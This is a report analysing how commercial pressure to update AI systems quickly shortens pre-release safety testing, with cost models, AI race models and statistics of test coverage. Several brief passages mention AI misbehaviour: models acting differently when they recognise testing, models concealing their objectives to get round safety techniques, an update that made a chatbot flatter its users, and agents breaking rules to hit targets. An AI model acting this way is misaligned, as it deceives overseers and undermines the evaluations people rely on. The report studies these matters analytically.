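# Economic incentives to modify AI systems rapidly and their effect on the safety of releases

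## What is modified, what is tested, and the argument that links them

Companies keep changing AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude after launch. They retrain the model behind the product, rewrite its instructions, connect it to new tools and adjust the filters around it. They have commercial reasons to make these changes often and release them early, since a better product attracts customers and a rival may otherwise release one first. But safety testing takes time, and a changed system may behave differently from the one testers examined. Some researchers therefore worry that the incentive to change systems quickly leads developers to test them less than safety requires.

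A modification here is any change to an AI system that can alter its behaviour. An update is a modification that reaches people who already use the system. Updates often keep the same product name, so customers may see no sign that anything has changed.

### How developers build and change a system

An AI product is built around a model, which turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by training. The first large training run, called pre-training, gives the model broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised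 chips.

Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers show it examples of good responses, then have it write its own, rate them, and adjust the weights so that highly rated kinds of response become more likely. They usually alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They also save checkpoints, which are versions of the model from particular points in training, and testers may see a different checkpoint from the one users get.

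Few developers publish how long each stage of training takes, but the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its models with their data and code, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pre-training and about 9 days of post-training for the institute's larger model. After the release, the institute ran the final stage of post-training for another 21 days, on 224 chips, compared with up to 1,024 for pre-training, and published the result as Olmo 3.1. Olmo is small beside the leading commercial models, and the team had already worked out its recipe on smaller models, so the day counts may not hold for other developers. But they too can probably produce a new version from a finished base model with a fraction of the original effort. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in about a year, each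 with new post-training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Developers can also modify a system without changing its weights, for example by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one for the Claude apps, which supplies current information, such as details of the company's products, and encourages certain behaviours. Anthropic revises it periodically. Because a system prompt is only text, a developer can rewrite it in hours. When a GPT-4o update made the model flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt the night it recognised the problem. The full rollback to the previous version took about another day.

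Developers also surround the model with tools, such as web search or the ability to run code, and with filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests or answers. Switching on a finished tool or making a filter stricter can be as quick as editing the prompt, but building a new tool or filter takes longer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists several less visible changes of this kind. A developer may change which documents the system looks up, which of several models receives a question, or how much computing power the system may spend on an answer. The paper places all of these in a "system layer", separate from the "model layer" of weights, and notes that current governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer although many changes after release happen in the system layer.

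That mismatch matters because a system's safety depends on more than its weights. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that help to improve themselves, points out that stored memories, rules for using tools, and workflows can each change behaviour while the weights stay the same. It therefore recommends testing the complete configuration that users will get. A developer that tests a model without its tools and then ships it with them has not tested that configuration.

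### What the tests can find

Pre-release testing covers every check on a system before users get it, whether by the developer or an outsider. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the system gives testers a fixed object to examine, and their findings hold until the next update, when someone has to test the system again.

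Much of this testing consists of evaluations, repeatable tests that score a model on a set of tasks or prompts. Because the questions stay the same, a developer can run them on the old and new versions to look for regressions, which are faults that the modification introduced into something that worked before. An evaluation finds only the kinds of fault that its questions cover. Test conditions also differ from real use, and Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

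Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Everyday use seldom reveals these capabilities, and companies and governments rely partly on the evaluations when they make decisions about releases. A low score is reassuring only to the extent that the testers got the model to perform at its best.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system behave harmfully. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this lets testers follow up a weakness as soon as they see one. But results vary with who does the work, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and whether the model has access to its tools. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating a failure to find problems as evidence of low risk, particularly when a red team has had little access or few resources, which include time.

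Two further checks are expert spot checks and A/B tests. In a spot check, experienced staff talk with a new version and judge whether it behaves well. They can notice an odd tone that test scores don't reflect, though a developer may find it hard to give a colleague's unease much weight when the scores are good. An A/B test gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These data show what people like, but they are a poor guide to harm that users enjoy or that falls on someone else. An A/B test also exposes real people to the new version before its full release.

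A modification may not go through all of this. OpenAI said in May 2025 that its checks for severe risks, such as bioweapons, were for models that might be at the frontier, meaning among the most capable in existence, and that its red-teaming was for those models and risky new kinds of product. So the depth of testing depends on how the developer classifies the change. Developers commonly publish a system card for a large launch, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. Developers still largely decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating that decision before release.

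### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the worry runs as follows.

1. Developers gain from changing their systems often and releasing each change early.
2. Any change can alter how safe a system is, including in ways that its makers did not intend.
3. Finding out whether a change has done so takes time.
4. Delay costs the developer more than it costs the people who would bear the harm of an unsafe release.
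5. Developers therefore test less than safety requires.

The first four claims are empirical, but the fifth is partly a matter of values, because deciding "what safety requires" involves deciding how much risk is tolerable and who may impose it on whom.

Premises 1 and 4 concern money, and "How the cost of delay shortens testing" examines the revenue at stake. The cost of delay is the revenue and market position that a developer loses for each day a release waits. Bengio and colleagues write that a company holding a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, while much of the potential harm falls on third parties and is often diffuse, late or hard to trace.

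An example with invented figures shows how the cost of delay and the developer's share of the harm combine. Suppose one more day of testing costs the developer $1 million in lost business and prevents, on average, $3 million of harm. If the developer would bear a quarter of that harm through lawsuits and departing customers, the extra day saves it $750,000, which is less than the day costs, so it releases. Even if users also lose $500,000 by waiting a day for the improvement, the total cost of the extra day is $1.5 million, half the harm it prevents. In symbols, a developer that considers only its own finances keeps testing while *s* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *h* is the harm that another day of testing prevents, *s* is the share of that harm the developer bears, and *c* is the cost of delay. If *s* were a half in the example, the extra day would save the developer $1.5 million, and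 it would keep testing. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over the size of *s*.

Theory supports the direction of the effect better than its size. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reviews formal models in which the advantage of being first makes unsafe development attractive to each competitor, even though it raises the chance of a harmful outcome. It also notes that, in behavioural studies, competition can make people take more risks, but the effect varies with the rules of the contest and with whether a person is ahead or behind. Nobody can use this work to predict how many days of testing a particular company will give up.

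"How a small change can undo earlier test results" covers Premise 2, and "Updates that went wrong in ChatGPT and Grok in 2025" gives examples. The premise is easy to underrate because developers do test for the obvious effects of a change. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports that further training in medicine also changed a model's answers about law. A test that counts correct answers can miss such changes because average accuracy may stay the same.

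Premise 3 is hardly in dispute as stated, but how long adequate testing takes and how long testers actually have are open questions, which "How much time testers get before a release" takes up. Adequate testing also depends on which tests are run. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited the length of answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of evaluations, run after the release while the company was investigating users' complaints, showed a 3% drop on one of them. Another month of the original tests would presumably have found nothing. Haste can make testing narrow as well as short, because writing new evaluations takes time, but a developer in no hurry can still fail to think of the right test. A bad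 update is therefore weak evidence for the conclusion unless something links the missing test to the pressure to release.

The conclusion also has to account for the cases in "Decisions to hold a model back while rivals release", where developers accepted the cost of delay. "Which modifications the disclosure rules cover" is relevant to whether anyone outside a company could check the conclusion, which is difficult at present. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the system in service is the one described in the safety documents.

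### The case for frequent updates

Critics of the argument can accept that competition hurries developers and still deny that safety suffers overall, because developers also use updates to repair faults. No test before release covers everything that millions of users will try, so developers collect complaints, monitor the system and issue corrections. Anthropic withdrew the line in Claude Code's system prompt four days after shipping it. If every modification had needed slow approval, the fault would have stayed in service longer. Premise 4 fails in such a case, because the people who lose from the delay are the ones the fault harms. "Release methods that limit the harm from each change" discusses the related view that some learning has to happen through release.

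The case for rapid updates as a way to repair safety problems depends on what most updates are for. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society, a civil-society organisation, examined 143 updates that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI listed in their public changelogs between October 2023 and January 2025. It judged that 61.1% could increase systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm, because they added features or abilities or made the model available to more people. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security. The larger figure counts updates that might raise risk, not updates found to have done so, and the smaller one may omit ordinary bug fixes that also made a system safer. Still, it is hard to justify the general pace of updates by the need for safety repairs if so few updates are mainly for that purpose. A developer could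 also release safety repairs quickly and take more time over new features.

The other half of the defence is that unsafe or unreliable products lose customers, and that a disaster could bring lawsuits and strict regulation on the whole industry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, acknowledges that competition can lead to earlier release and less evaluation, but argues that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Specialists disagree about how strong these restraints are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, one comment says market forces will push firms to release models even when they privately expect serious harm. Another says developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, because they fear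 the backlash.

Both comments may be right about different harms. A programmer whose assistant gets worse notices within days and can switch to a competitor, so the developer bears a large share of the damage and has good reason to prevent it. A person whose likeness appears in a fake intimate image may never have been a customer of the company whose system produced it, and so cannot put the same pressure on the company by leaving.

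## How the cost of delay shortens testing

The best evidence of what it costs a developer to delay a release comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for its first sale of shares to the public. In a prospectus, a company must tell investors how it makes money and what could go wrong.

### What a late release costs

Anthropic charges most of its customers by use. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on an earlier draft, put revenue from these customers at about $3.8 billion of the company's nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, with subscriptions bringing in $789 million. Anthropic calls charging by use its "pay-for-intelligence" model and expects it to supply most of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

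Revenue can shift quickly between companies when customers pay by use. A subscriber who hears of a better product may still pay until the end of the month or year, but a business that pays by use can send its next request to another company. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, point out that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a cut by any one of them would matter.

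Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. The cost of delaying a release depends on how much the new model would add to total sales, which this figure doesn't isolate. Existing customers move to each new model from the previous one, so most revenue would come from recent models even if new releases added nothing to total sales. Anthropic does say that each new version of Claude has boosted sales, and without that boost it would have little reason to release models quickly.

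Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus. That is about $183 million a day. As a rough estimate, if a new model raised sales by 1%, each day's delay would cost about $1.8 million in revenue, and if it raised them by 10%, about $18 million. Some of this revenue would only come later, because customers who want the new model may wait for it. But a customer who leaves in the meantime may spend elsewhere for years.

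Lost revenue does more damage when costs are fixed. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, and Reuters reported that its long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion by early 2026. Muppidi and Hirsch cite a *New York Times* tally of up to $807 billion, which includes contracts that Anthropic can leave. For example, it can end a deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, while a $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. Anthropic has to book much of this capacity before it knows how much its customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It therefore warns that if it grows more slowly than it expects, it could run short of cash and face a higher risk of default. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this among the main risks in the prospectus.

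A week's delay doesn't reduce the rent on those chips, so most of the revenue it loses is lost profit. The effect is weaker when computing power is scarce, because if customers of the existing models already keep the chips busy, a late release leaves few of them idle. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* describes a company that is struggling to get enough computing power.

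Delay also matters more the sooner a model loses its lead. Hürriyet Daily News reports that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. It also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models, which anyone can download and modify, lag closed ones by about four months on average. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, gives leads on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, a half-life of six to 12 months, though this is an analyst's judgement and not a measurement. If that is about right, two more weeks of testing take up between 4% and 8% of the time in which a lead shrinks by half. Two weeks is also more than a tenth of the roughly four months that open models take to catch up.

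The weeks lost to a delay may be the most profitable ones, because prices fall quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI began charging a fifth of the earlier price for one of its flagship models, and in September Anthropic made Claude Opus, its flagship line, 20% cheaper. Hürriyet Daily News also cites the research firm Morningstar, which found that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance had dropped 97% since the end of 2024. If rivals keep to their schedules, a developer that releases a model late loses part of the period when it can charge the most for it.

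Some customers do switch models, but only for some tasks. On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to many models, open models handled 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to have sent bulk work to cheap models and kept paying a lot for work where quality mattered.

Anthropic warns investors that, because of the safety measures it takes, its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept fewer limits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also says new models might develop so quickly that it lacks the time to evaluate and safeguard them. This is a different time pressure, because the next model could be ready before testers have finished with the last one even if no customer is about to leave.

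The two warnings show that Anthropic thinks safety costs enough that investors need to know about it. They don't show that the company has cut a test short, because companies fill the risk section of a prospectus with things that might happen, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits.

Anthropic's third quarter is a rough test of how customers respond when a developer falls behind. Its revenue grew by 45%, after growing by 145% in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz blames a period when its models compared poorly with those of rivals. Users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown was due to quality. If he is even partly right, falling behind costs a developer money within months. But Anthropic had not been slow to release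 models, as those three versions of Opus show. A developer that ships a worse product because it skipped tests to save two weeks may lose the sales it was trying to protect.

### When a developer stops testing

A small model shows how these costs affect testing time. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a modification has a probability *p*₀ of containing a serious fault, and that testing for *T* days leaves the fault undetected with probability

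*p*₀ × e^(−*kT*).

Here *k* measures how fast testing finds faults. When *k* is 0.1, each day of testing removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, and a week removes about half. Each day also costs the developer an amount *c* in lost business. If the fault reaches users, the developer bears harm *H* through lawsuits, departing customers and repairs. Its total expected cost is

*cT* + *p*₀ × e^(−*kT*) × *H*.

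The first part rises with every day of testing and the second part falls. The total is lowest when one more day would prevent exactly as much expected harm as it costs, which gives

*T* = (1/*k*) × ln(*k* × *p*₀ × *H* / *c*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *k* × *p*₀ × *H* is less than *c*, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, and a developer that considers only its own finances does none.

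With *k* at 0.1 and *p*₀ at 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Cost of delay per day | Harm the developer bears | Days of testing | Chance that a fault reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $500 million | 16 | 4% |
| $4 million | $500 million | 9 | 8% |
| $2 million | $2.5 billion | 32 | 0.8% |

In the last row, the developer bears all the harm, including the four-fifths that would otherwise fall on other people, so it tests for twice as long. The extra 16 days cost about $32 million and reduce the total expected harm from $100 million to $20 million, so they are worth the cost.

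That comparison assumes that a day's delay costs society as much as it costs the developer, which is doubtful. When a customer moves to a rival, the rival gains the sale that the developer loses, so society loses much less than $2 million a day and the best testing time is longer than 32 days. Users also lose something while they wait for a useful improvement, which is a reason for shorter testing.

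Because of the logarithm, doubling the cost of delay always removes about seven days of testing when *k* is 0.1, whether the developer planned to test for ten days or 50. The risk is more sensitive and doubles with the cost of delay, from 4% to 8% in the table, because the lost days of testing would have caught more faults.

The developer also has to guess most of these numbers. It can work out the cost of delay from its sales figures, but it can't look up the probability of an undiscovered fault or the harm that fault would do. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and may get them wrong. If a team under commercial pressure persuades itself that the harm would be half its true size, the effect on testing is the same as doubling the cost of delay, even if nobody in the company decides to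 trade safety for revenue.

Developers can shorten testing without weakening it by speeding up the tests. If *k* were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the developer in the first row would test for about 12 days instead of 16, and the chance of a fault would still fall to 2%. More staff and computing power can raise *k*, and Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments in the middle of 2026. But some testing is hard to speed up. An outside expert needs time to learn how a system behaves, and a fault that appears only after weeks of use will not appear in a day even if a hundred people look for it.

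The value of *k* can also fall. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". At first, a lower *k* makes the developer test for longer. At 0.05, it would test for 18 days in the first row's case and still leave an 8% chance of a fault. When *k* falls to 0.02, a day of testing finds too little to justify its cost, and the formula gives no testing. A developer that considers only its own finances therefore has a reason to release sooner when its tests stop working well.

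The model assumes that the system has one fault and that testing always finds it eventually, but the tests on Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 ran for weeks without including the kind of question that revealed the problem. It also assumes that a developer decides when to stop testing by this calculation alone, whereas real companies have launch dates, legal duties and staff who care about safety for its own sake. The reported lengths of actual tests, in "How much time testers get before a release", are a better guide to practice than the figures above.

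### Repairing faults after release

Developers can repair AI systems after release, which lowers *H*. Suppose the fault costs the developer $25 million for each day it stays in service and takes 20 days to find and repair. The harm is then $500 million, as in the first row. If better monitoring cuts the 20 days to ten, the harm falls to $250 million. The formula then gives nine days of testing instead of 16, and the chance of releasing the fault rises from 4% to 8%.

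Twice as many faults now reach users and each does half as much harm, so the expected harm is the same as before. The developer stops testing when another day would prevent only $2 million of harm to itself. Since a day of testing removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the developer stops when its own remaining expected harm is $20 million, however quickly repairs arrive. If other people bear four times as much harm as the developer, the total is $100 million in both cases. The developer has used the whole benefit of faster repair to release a week earlier. Faster repair reduces the expected harm only when repair already takes less than four days, because by then the developer has no testing left to cut.

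This exact cancellation depends on the form of the model, and a developer with a fixed minimum of testing would not behave this way. But the tendency is old in software, and Arora, Caulkins and Telang analysed it in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006). A software company pays once to write a patch and can copy it to every customer for almost nothing, whereas a car maker has to repair each car. The larger the market, the cheaper the patch is per customer, and the stronger the company's reason to release a product early with more faults and repair it later.

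Despite the paper's title, in their model a company without competitors releases its product later and with fewer faults than would be best for society. In this report's terms, that can happen when users lose more by waiting than the seller does. The result is a reason not to assume that every early release comes too early, although AI developers do have competitors.

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can rely on early release and quick repair more than a traditional software company can, because users don't have to install the repair. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. This may well be the better policy when the fault is an irritating change of tone, but it is a poor one when the harm is done in the first hours. A developer can withdraw a model that helped someone plan a cyberattack, but the attacker keeps the plan. The ability to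 patch should therefore shorten only the tests for reversible faults. In practice, a developer runs the tests for reversible and irreversible faults before the same launch date, so pressure to bring that date forward affects both.

### What rivals add

In the model so far, the cost of delay is fixed. In a competitive market, it depends on what other developers do, because a delay costs most when a rival is about to release something better. When one developer hurries, delaying a release to test it therefore costs the others more.

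Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied an extreme form of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is subtracted from its capability. The team with the highest result wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's level of safety. A team's enmity measures how much it minds losing to a rival. At 0, it doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

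If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader settles on a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the leader were more careful, the team behind would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake. Extra teams can also increase the danger, and so can information, because teams that know exactly how close their rivals are know how much safety they must give up to stay ahead. AI developers have much of this information, because they publish their benchmark scores and can try one another's products on the day of release.

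*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models the race over many rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and take time, or skips them and moves *v* times as fast. Developers share the income from each round in proportion to their speed, so one that moves at 1.5 times the safe speed takes 60% of it against a single safe rival. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that has skipped precautions has a probability *r* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

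Suppose a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but has an even chance of disaster, and only the prize counts, adjusted for how soon it arrives. Two careful developers can each expect half the prize, or 0.50. Two careless developers can each expect 0.375, because the prize arrives sooner but each has an even chance of losing it. If only one is careless, that developer can expect 0.75 and the careful one gets nothing. Each developer therefore gains by being careless, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both were careful.

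This conflict exists when the risk of disaster, *r*, lies between 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*), where *v* is the speed advantage. For *v* = 1.5, that range is 33% to 78%. Above the range, the risk is high enough that developers choose to be careful anyway. Below it, carelessness benefits the group as well as each member. Even with a speed advantage of 10% (*v* = 1.1), the conflict exists for risks between 9% and 70%.

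The earlier argument about testing time relied on the developer bearing only part of the harm. In this model, the developer that takes the risk bears all the harm the model counts, yet it still takes too much risk because a cautious developer loses the race. Making developers pay for the damage they do may therefore not be enough by itself when the winner takes nearly everything. If outsiders were hurt as well, carelessness would be bad for society over a wider range of risks.

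Han and colleagues found that repeated interaction did not improve the outcome, although it often helps in problems of this kind because each side can punish the other later. They tested this by adding developers that begin carefully and then copy whatever the other did in the previous round. They then let careful developers slow down careless ones, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, though this also slowed the careful developers somewhat. If the prize is large and the sanction brings the careless developer to a halt, careful development wins throughout the zone of conflict. But sanctions can also slow down harmless innovation where the risk is low. Rewards for careful developers, such as shared knowledge or staff, avoided that problem in several of the scenarios they studied and also sped up development.

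Someone has to detect the carelessness first. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private inspectors to the same race. The government requires each developer to use an inspector, who can either pay for good detection methods or use poor ones. Paying inspectors for each careless developer they catch discourages them from investing in better methods. Developers can see which inspectors are good and behave carefully under them, so good inspectors catch nobody and earn nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying inspectors unless they turn out to have missed something they should have found. The same reasoning applies to any outside tester whose fee or reputation depends on finding faults, since a good tester may get its best results by making developers more careful before the test begins.

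*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, examines whether rivals can agree to be careful. It treats safety as a collective action problem, in which everybody would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Cooperation becomes more likely when developers trust one another, share the gains from it, and would all lose from its collapse. It also helps if a company that cooperates alone loses little and a company that cheats gains little. These last two conditions are hard to meet in this market because customers can move quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will not slow its most advanced work alone and wants the rest of the industry to slow down too, as one would expect of a company that fears being the only one to cooperate.

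The simple formula with a moderate cost of delay describes the release of an ordinary update better than a winner-takes-all race does. In Armstrong's and Han's models, whoever finishes second gets little or nothing. But a company that ships a better programming assistant two weeks late loses about two weeks of extra sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% even in a third quarter that was poor by its own standards.

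Developers may instead think that the cost of a delay grows over time. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and that the company will lose to its rivals without this. On that view, a two-week delay to a model used in research also delays its successors. The view could affect safety even if it is wrong. Han and colleagues warn that merely believing in a race can lead people to cut corners on safety.

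### When customers bear the cost of accidents

Competition can also increase spending on safety, if the competitors themselves are harmed by accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. In one example, travel agencies use the provider's chatbot to answer customers. If it gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the provider's. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safe, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then decide how much to spend on further safety training before they compete for customers.

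Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so part of what it gains by being safer is a loss to its rivals. The provider, which trains the AI, may spend too little, even in a market where customers care about accidents, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees.

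Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and focuses on everyday errors that more training data can reduce. The AI provider in his analysis also has no launch date to meet. We therefore can't use the paper to determine whether competition shortens testing, but it does refute the view that competition always makes companies neglect safety.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard increases investment whether it applies to the provider or to the businesses that use the model, though a strict one reduces profits and may drive the provider out of the market. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari modelled one provider and one business that adapts the provider's AI for a particular use. They found that a weak standard imposed only on the business can make the final product less safe, because the provider can leave the business to do work that the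 provider would otherwise have done. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler assumptions about the cost of safety and to the absence of competition and detailed bargaining in their model. Neither model has been tested against a real market, so the disagreement mainly shows that the effect of a standard can depend heavily on who has to meet it.

### How strong the opposing pressures are

Reputation is probably the strongest commercial reason for a developer to test well. Anthropic presents itself as a responsible company and uses its concern for safety to attract business customers, as KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) notes. A company that does this has more to lose from a visible failure than one that makes no claims about safety.

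But developers share part of their reputation. Anthropic warns investors that a serious accident with another company's AI could also damage its own business, through public backlash and sweeping regulation. An accident with Anthropic's AI must pose the same risk to its rivals. If one developer's unsafe release harms the reputation of all developers, the one responsible bears only a fraction of the damage. Each developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals to test more, which may help explain why some ask for rules that would bind everyone.

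The law can make a developer pay for harm to people who were never its customers, which concern for reputation seldom does. Anthropic acknowledges that people could sue it over harm its models cause. Such lawsuits could restrain a developer effectively when the harm is moderate, because a company with $132 billion in cash and investments can pay a $500 million judgment but has reason to avoid one. They work less well when the harm is slow, scattered or hard to trace.

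Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. A court can't collect more than a company owns, so harm beyond that amount doesn't add to the company's losses. Insurance would normally help, because an insurer that had to pay for a disaster would charge careless companies more and might require particular tests. But Anthropic tells investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Without insurance, a company bears more of a moderate loss itself, which encourages care, but no outsider with money at stake checks its tests.

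Business customers might also slow developers down because any change to a model can break something they have built on it. PitchBook argues that Claude Code is so deeply embedded in its customers' software pipelines and compliance rules that a rival's better model won't easily displace it. If so, a late release loses few customers, and the cost of delay is lower than the price cuts and short-lived leads suggest. But these customers would also find it hard to leave after a bad update. High switching costs may therefore not lengthen testing, because they reduce both *H* and *c*, and the formula depends on the ratio between them.

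The evidence on how loyal these customers are is mixed. The Indian Express reports that customers who were with Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, even after allowing for those who had left. That shows how fast the use of AI has grown, but it would look much the same whether customers were quick or slow to punish mistakes. Hindustan Times, however, reports that Meta and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's largest customers, have been pushing their staff to use in-house tools, and that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, rose tenfold in less than three months. These customers were responding to price, quality and their own strategic interests. None of these figures measures how customers respond to a safety failure, so they don't show how far the market punishes one.

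A company's own rules can also protect time for testing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. After the sale, its founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the board. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to force a release. The founders can accept the cost of delay, and in 2026 Anthropic put off training a powerful model over security concerns, but they can also decide that falling behind is the greater danger.

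## How a small change can undo earlier test results

A test result applies to the version of the system that was tested. After a modification, the developer can rely on the old result only if the modification did not change the tested behaviour. Many modifications don't change it, but some made for reasons unrelated to safety make a system less safe.

### How much a clean test result rules out

Even for an unchanged system, a test with no failures rules out only failure rates above a certain limit. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of doing something harmful in any one conversation. The probability that it gets through *n* independent test conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this probability less than 5%. The limit is *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

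After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, 100 million conversations would include 300,000 failures. The true number may be far smaller, or zero, but 1,000 tests aren't enough to determine which.

The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another, so near-copies of the same test add little. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which they updated in 2026, studied AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. They gave each agent work in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to reach a target. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, but those runs covered only 40 scenarios, each with two wordings. Li and colleagues therefore counted 40 tests, not 80, and calculated that the failure rate could be as high as 8.8%.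 (The simple formula gives 7.5%, and theirs is slightly stricter.)

Small samples also make it hard to notice that a new version is worse. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The new version still has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, in which case its score is the same as the old one's. Over 100 million conversations, failures would rise from 1,000 to 100,000.

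A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on most attempts and a harmful answer on another. If the harmful answer comes up 1% of the time, a tester who asks once will almost certainly miss it, while one who asks 50 times has about a 40% chance of seeing it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in their expected number of failures after deployment.

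Testers can partly make up for a small sample by extrapolating. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce a given bad behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, so they could forecast failures for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But such a forecast describes only the model they tested, so the data must be collected again after an update.

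### How further training weakens refusals

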